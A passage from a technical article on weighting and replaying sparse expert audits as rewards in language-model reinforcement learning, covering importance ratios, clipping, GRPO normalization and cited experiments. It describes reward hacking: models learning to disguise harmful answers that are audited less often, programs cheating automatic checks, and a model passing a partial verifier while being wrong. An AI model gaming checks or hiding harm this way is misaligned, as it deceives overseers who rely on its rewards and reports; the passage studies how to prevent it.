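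Weights use every verdict in the shorter run, and their effect may not fade within three epochs, as in Byrd and Lipton's BERT experiment. But the collapses that LaBonte and colleagues observed came within 20 epochs, by which time their models had nearly fitted the training data. The number of epochs needed to fit the data that closely depends on the model and the number of examples.

The number of epochs is therefore an unreliable guide to when the effect of weights or replay will fade. A better guide is the model's accuracy on the routine verdicts it trained on, compared with its accuracy on held-out ones. If training accuracy keeps rising while held-out accuracy stalls or falls, the model has probably started to memorize, and showing it the same routine verdicts again is unlikely to help.

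## Scaling or replaying audited rewards in reinforcement learning

So far, training has used a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training data, and the expert's verdict becomes a reward, such as +1 for an acceptable output and −1 for a harmful one. The simplest training rule, the policy gradient, changes the parameters by

(step size) · (reward) · (gradient of the output's log-probability).

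Training makes an output more likely if its reward is positive and less likely if its reward is negative. To correct for the audit rate p, training multiplies each audited reward by 1/p and gives unaudited outputs a reward of zero. Because the update is proportional to the reward, the Horvitz–Thompson proof implies that it equals, on average, the update from auditing every output.

### Which premises fail

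Importance weights gradually lose their effect when the training set is fixed, the model can fit all of it, and training continues long after the model has done so. None of these conditions holds if the model generates new outputs for every update and training uses each verdict once. The weight then affects that one update, and there are no later passes over the same verdict to weaken its effect.

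A reward also differs from a label in that training maximizes its average instead of fitting it, so weights can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a model can write a harmful answer to a prompt in a plain style or a disguised one. Experts audit 50% of the plain answers and 5% of the disguised ones, and each answer they judge harmful gets a reward of −1. Without weights, the plain style averages −0.5 and the disguised style −0.05, so training teaches the model to disguise the harm. With weights of 2 and 20, both styles average −1, however long training lasts.

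The weights have this lasting effect only if they differ between answers to the same prompt. If the audit rate depends only on the prompt, the weight multiplies every reward for that prompt by the same number, and the best answer stays the same. A model flexible enough to give the best answer to every prompt would therefore learn to give the same answers with or without weights, much like a network that fits every label. Routine and high-risk outputs mostly answer different prompts, so their weights would mainly affect which prompts the model improves on first and which it favours when it can't do well on all of them.

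The premises of the fading result hold again when training reuses a stored set of audits. For an output with a reward of +1, the policy gradient equals the gradient of the usual loss for a correct label, so training repeatedly on stored positive verdicts amounts to ordinary classifier training. Stored negative verdicts behave differently, as a small example shows.

### One verdict with a weight of 10

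A model answers "yes" or "no", and its only parameter is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of "yes". The logit starts at 0, so q, the probability of "yes", starts at 0.5. The model answers "yes", an expert audits the answer, and the verdict has a weight of 10. The step size is 0.5, and the gradient of the log-probability of "yes" is 1 − q.

If the reward is +1, a single scaled step adds 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 = 2.5 to the logit, which raises q to 0.92. Ten ordinary steps on the same verdict raise it only to 0.83. If the reward is −1, the ten ordinary steps have the larger effect, lowering q to 0.02, while the scaled step lowers it to 0.08.

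The asymmetry comes from the factor 1 − q. Rewarding "yes" makes it more likely, so 1 − q falls from 0.5 to 0.19 by the tenth replay, and each replay changes the logit less than the last. Punishing "yes" makes it less likely, so 1 − q rises from 0.5 to 0.97, and each replay changes the logit more than the last. After 100 replays of the negative verdict, the logit is about −49, and the model would answer "yes" less than once in 10²¹ attempts.

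Replaying a harmful verdict can therefore be riskier than scaling it, even though small steps avoid overshooting when there is a target. Pushing one output's probability this low may also change a language model's answers to many other prompts.

### Correcting for an older model

The ten replays treat "yes" as if the model kept giving that answer at its original rate. After a few negative steps it would rarely do so, and fresh data would contain few such answers to punish. The standard off-policy correction multiplies each update by the importance ratio, which is the output's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. In the example, this ratio is q/0.5, so a replay changes the logit by

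0.5 · (reward) · (q/0.5) · (1 − q) = (reward) · q · (1 − q).

The product q(1 − q) has the same value at 0.9 as at 0.1, so positive and negative verdicts now have mirror-image effects.

| Probability of "yes" after training | Reward +1 | Reward −1 |
|---|---|---|
| One step with weight 10 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Ten replays, uncorrected | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Ten replays, corrected | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Two steps with weight 5, uncorrected | 0.86 | 0.04 |
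| Two steps with weight 5, corrected | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The ratio rises to about 1.7 for the positive verdict, which strengthens the later replays, and falls to about 0.26 for the negative one, which weakens them. Even 100 corrected replays of the negative verdict would leave q at about 1%. The correction doesn't change the single scaled step, because the ratio is 1 when the model has just written the output.

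The audit weight 1/p corrects for which outputs the experts checked, and the importance ratio corrects for changes in the model since then. A replayed audit needs both, so its full weight is (1/p) × (new probability/old probability). If a routine output with an audit weight of 20 has become half as likely, its full weight is now 10. The expert's verdict on that output is still as valid as before, but the output makes up a smaller share of what the model now produces.

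The ratio is hard to use on long outputs because it is the product of the ratios for each token. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1% less likely, the whole output's ratio is 0.007, and if each becomes 1% more likely, it is 145. Many methods therefore apply a separate ratio to each token and limit its effect. A common rule, called clipping, ignores a token once its ratio moves outside a set range in the direction the reward pushes it.

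In the yes/no example, with clipping at 0.8 and 1.2, only the first two of the ten replays would have any effect. The probability would stop at 0.62 for the positive verdict and 0.38 for the negative one. The single scaled step would not be clipped, because its ratio is 1. Clipping can therefore remove most of a weight that training applies through replay, but it does not limit a large weight on a fresh output.

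Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, tested the importance-ratio correction and the clipping separately. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on arithmetic puzzles with GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group average. With two updates per batch of answers, removing the correction made almost no difference over 300 steps, while removing the clipping made training unstable. With one update per batch, the ratio was always 1, so clipping had no effect, and training collapsed during an 800-step run.

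The yes/no example suggests why the correction mattered so little. After two replays, the corrected and uncorrected probabilities differ by less than 0.01, but after ten replays of a negative verdict, the corrected probability is 0.13 and the uncorrected one is 0.02. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to training with few updates per batch, so it doesn't justify replaying an old audit many times without correction.

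### Sampling by weight instead of multiplying

Older reinforcement learning research compared scaling and resampling on problems with known answers. An and colleagues' third experiment used 32 states arranged in a ring, with a learner that estimated the long-run reward from each state. The data came from one trajectory of 100,000 steps in which the agent favoured one direction, but the learner had to predict the rewards of an agent that moves left and right equally often. Reweighting multiplied each update by the importance ratio. Resampling chose a direction with equal odds, then drew a stored move in that direction from the same state.

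Resampling gave nearly the same result as data from the intended agent, while reweighting got worse as the two agents became less alike. The step size was 0.1 throughout, so a smaller one might have narrowed the gap. Weights can have a lasting effect in this task because moving left and moving right from the same state give different targets. A single estimate can't match both, so it ends up at an average that depends on the weights.

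In the four-room test described earlier, Schlegel and colleagues used weights close to those in the audit example. The learner predicted how soon an agent that always moves down would hit a wall. The data came from an agent that moved down 25% of the time in most states and 5% of the time in 25 selected ones. Each downward move therefore had a weight of 4 or 20, and all other moves had a weight of zero. Their method draws moves from a buffer of the latest 2,500 in proportion to these weights and then makes ordinary updates.

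They also tested capped weights. Even a cap of 1, which removes the difference between weights of 4 and 20, worked better than no cap, though resampling worked better still. They suggest that the cap did little harm because only one action per state counted. All the useful moves from a state had the same weight, so the cap changed the speed of learning but not the solution. The same cap would be harmful in the example with plain and disguised answers, where the weights correct a comparison between answers to one prompt.

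Resampling from a finite buffer is slightly biased because the buffer's average weight differs from its long-run value. Schlegel and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks in proportion to one over the buffer size and that multiplying each update by the buffer's average weight removes it.

Prioritized replay combines frequent draws with smaller weights. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, trained agents to play Atari video games from a memory of the latest million moves. The agent replays a move more often if its last prediction for that move had a large error. Left alone, this would change what the agent learns, so each update also gets a weight of

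(1/(N · P))^β,

where N is the number of stored moves and P is the probability of drawing this one. At β = 1, the weight cancels the extra draws exactly. A move drawn ten times as often as average then has one tenth of the weight, so its total influence is unchanged but arrives in ten smaller steps. Schaul and colleagues start with a smaller β and raise it to 1 by the end of training, on the reasoning that bias matters most near convergence.

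When Schaul and colleagues added prioritized replay to the original agent, its median score on 49 games rose from 48% to 106% of human performance. For a stronger agent on 57 games, the median rose from 111% to 128%. These gains come from choosing informative moves to replay, so they don't show that replaying a verdict works better than weighting it. Schaul and colleagues also warn that replaying a small set of moves too often leads to overfitting.

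One test on imbalanced labels removed 99% of the training images of five handwritten digits. Sampling images according to their errors, without information about the imbalance, worked nearly as well as multiplying the rare digits' losses by 100. This result is useful when group labels are missing, but it shows no advantage for replay when the right weights are known.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) prove in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* that any scheme for drawing some examples more often has the same expected gradient as uniform draws with a suitably changed loss. Suppose two stored moves have errors of 1 and 3. Uniform draws with squared loss give gradients of 1 and 3, which average 2. Drawing the second move three times as often and using a gradient of 2 for both gives the same average, and each move contributes the same share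 of it. But every step now has the same size, so the variance is zero. Drawing in proportion to gradient size is also the variance-minimizing rule from the earlier comparison of resampling and reweighting.

Fujimoto and colleagues then built two methods with the same expected gradient, one that changes how samples are drawn and one that changes the loss. On five simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each, they found no meaningful difference between the two. On the hardest task the methods scored 7,856 and 8,266, with overlapping error ranges, compared with 6,438 for the agent without either change. But on ten Atari games, the method that changed the sampling improved on prioritized replay by 53% on average (25% at the median), while the one that changed the loss improved the mean by 4.5% and lowered the median by 9%.

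Replay can therefore work better than an equivalent weight, at least in games where rewards are rare or come late. But these agents kept adding new moves to their memories, so the result is about how efficiently they learned and is weak evidence about where training on a fixed set of verdicts ends up.

### Replay in language models

Replay is appealing for language models because generating answers takes most of the computation, and each expert verdict costs even more than generating an answer. The results depend heavily on how old the stored answers are and how they are used in training.

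Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 200 steps. They tested two simple forms of replay that draw each batch from a pool of fresh and stored answers. The largest model's average accuracy on five benchmarks was 26.9% and 26.0% with these two forms, and 27.8% without replay.

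Their own design reached 29.4%. It trains on every fresh answer plus half as many stored ones, favours stored answers whose rewards differed most from their group's average, and deletes answers after ten training steps. The gain over no replay is smaller than the standard deviation of 2.3 points across their three runs with this design, and a single run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed no gain. The age limit appeared to matter, since raising it from 10 to 60 steps lowered accuracy from 16.6% to 15.3% in single runs with the middle-sized model.

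Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that their updates are biased. They use the importance ratio only within a clipped objective and don't correct for favoring certain stored answers. They also keep each answer's original comparison with its group, although the current model might do better or worse on that prompt. An absolute verdict such as "harmful" avoids this last problem because its meaning doesn't depend on the other answers in the group.

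*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) finds that much older answers can still be useful. It tests a method that generates a large set of answers and then makes many updates on it. The method matched or beat standard GRPO's average accuracy on four of five models. Looser clipping helped it learn quickly from old answers at first but made training unstable later.

The correction can also fail. *Probe the Harness* (2026) reports tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. When every update used answers generated 32 updates earlier, training with truncated importance ratios ended with average rewards of 0.002 or less in four runs. Another method reached 0.73 to 0.86 with the same delay, so the stored answers still contained a usable signal. These figures come from an initial comparison in a study about checking experimental set-ups, and they don't establish a general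 limit on how old stored answers can be.

Researchers differ in practice on whether to correct replayed answers with importance sampling. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) fills part of each batch from a buffer of recent answers and corrects for the reuse with the importance ratio, because uncorrected reuse biases the gradient. *ExGRPO* (2025) notes that three earlier replay methods omit this correction. A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), observes that importance sampling often makes learning unstable or inefficient.

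*RLEP* (2025) collects only answers that an automatic check has confirmed as correct and adds some of them to each new group. In the yes/no example, positive verdicts are safer to replay than negative ones, because each repetition has less effect than the last. But a model can't learn which harmful outputs to avoid from correct answers alone, and experts may have spent most of their time judging those harmful outputs.

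### When audits supply only part of the reward

Many systems reward every output with an automatic check and use audits to correct its mistakes. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li and colleagues compared ways to do this on the programming task described earlier. Weighting by 1/p suppressed cheating, but in all three runs, accuracy on new problems ended 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points below that of their own method, which first audits groups where few programs passed.

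Those groups matter because GRPO reinforces a rare success strongly. It usually scores each program by subtracting the group's average reward from the program's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one program in eight passes, it scores +2.65, but if seven pass, each of the seven scores only +0.38. An undetected cheat therefore does the most damage when it is the only program that passes.

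A full audit ended within about two points of Li and colleagues' method on new problems. They therefore attribute the lower accuracy of the unbiased corrections to noise and to the choice of which programs to audit, not to the weights' target. In one run, choosing audits by the number of passes closed most of the gap for a related correction. An unbiased weight can thus be a poor choice if its noise harms a model that generates its own later training data.

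Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the audit weight. For example, a group might contain eight passing programs, seven with a reward of 1.2 and one caught cheat. The cheat's normalized score is −2.65 whether its reward is the weighted −5.94 calculated earlier for an audit rate of 28% or the unweighted −0.8, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the cheat's distance from the average. If training subtracts only the average, the scores are −6.25 and −1.75, and their ratio is exactly 1/0.28. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) notes that GRPO without this division gives a gradient estimate proportional to an unbiased one, so that version suits audit weights better. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, and adaptive step sizes, which shrink steps when gradients are large, may also reduce the effect of a large weight.

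In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show how much even partial audits can help. Their model had to replace digits according to rules, but the automatic verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a wrong answer that would pass this check. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the model passed the check 99.4% of the time but was correct only 2.2% of the time.

They then added a correction that uses audits to make accepted errors less likely. To protect progress on the automatic check, they removed the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. Averaged over five runs with a small model of half a billion parameters, correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. Every accepted answer had the same chance of being audited, so the test shows that sparse audits can work but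 doesn't test unequal weights.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no method using only the automatic check's results can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Replaying those results would not help, because they don't show which accepted answers are wrong.

### Three ways to use the 1,400 audits

Suppose the 1,400 verdicts from the audit example are new and each is used as a reward. Scaling and replay both make a routine verdict count ten times as much as a high-risk one. Training could combine the two by capping the routine weight at 10 instead of 20 and showing each routine verdict twice. The cap alone would cut the routine outputs' influence from 80% to 67%, and showing each routine verdict twice would bring it back to 80%.

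| | Scaling | Replay | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, routine and high-risk | 20 and 2 | Equal | 10 and 2 |
| Showings, routine and high-risk | 1 and 1 | 10 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Total showings | 1,400 | 5,000 | 1,800 |
| Updates with batches of 32 | 44 | 156 | 56 |
| Relative gradient noise | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The noise figures are based on An and colleagues' variance formula and the assumption that gradients have the same typical length in both groups. The mixture removes about 60% of the noise that scaling adds but requires 29% more showings.

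Scaling has the least bias if training uses the verdicts soon after the model writes the outputs. Its average update is correct at the start, as long as no later normalization removes the weights. Replay without the importance ratio pushes too hard against outputs with negative verdicts, and replay with the ratio can become noisy on long outputs. Combining scaling with replay needs less correction than replay alone, because the model has less time to change over two showings than over ten.

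Replay also has the biggest problem with staleness. By its last batch, the model has gone through about 155 updates since it wrote the outputs, compared with 43 for scaling. Larger batches would reduce both numbers, and scaling could use all 1,400 verdicts in a single update. An age limit of ten updates, which worked best for Yoo and colleagues, would end replay long before it had shown every routine verdict ten times. Their updates were a different size, so the best limit may differ here, but an age limit would still conflict with repeating the verdicts that many times.

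Scaling carries little risk of memorization if the experts supply new verdicts for every round, because each verdict appears only once. Showing the model 400 routine verdicts ten times each brings back the risks of repeated data, and the model may learn those particular outputs instead of the experts' standard. Showing them twice is much less likely to cause this, but reusing the same stored verdicts over many rounds would eventually create the same problem.

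Scaling is therefore the natural starting point when audits are fresh, and the mixture is worth trying if a few large weights make training unstable. Heavy replay makes more sense when new verdicts are unavailable, preferably with an age limit, importance ratios and some fresh outputs in every batch. Negative verdicts need the most care, because replaying them without correction makes each further step against the rejected outputs larger.

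Keeping these options open requires recording some data at the time of the audit. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores each full episode with its reward, its collection step and the probabilities the model gave its tokens. An audit store should also include p for each output, because without it nobody can later work out how many outputs a verdict should represent.
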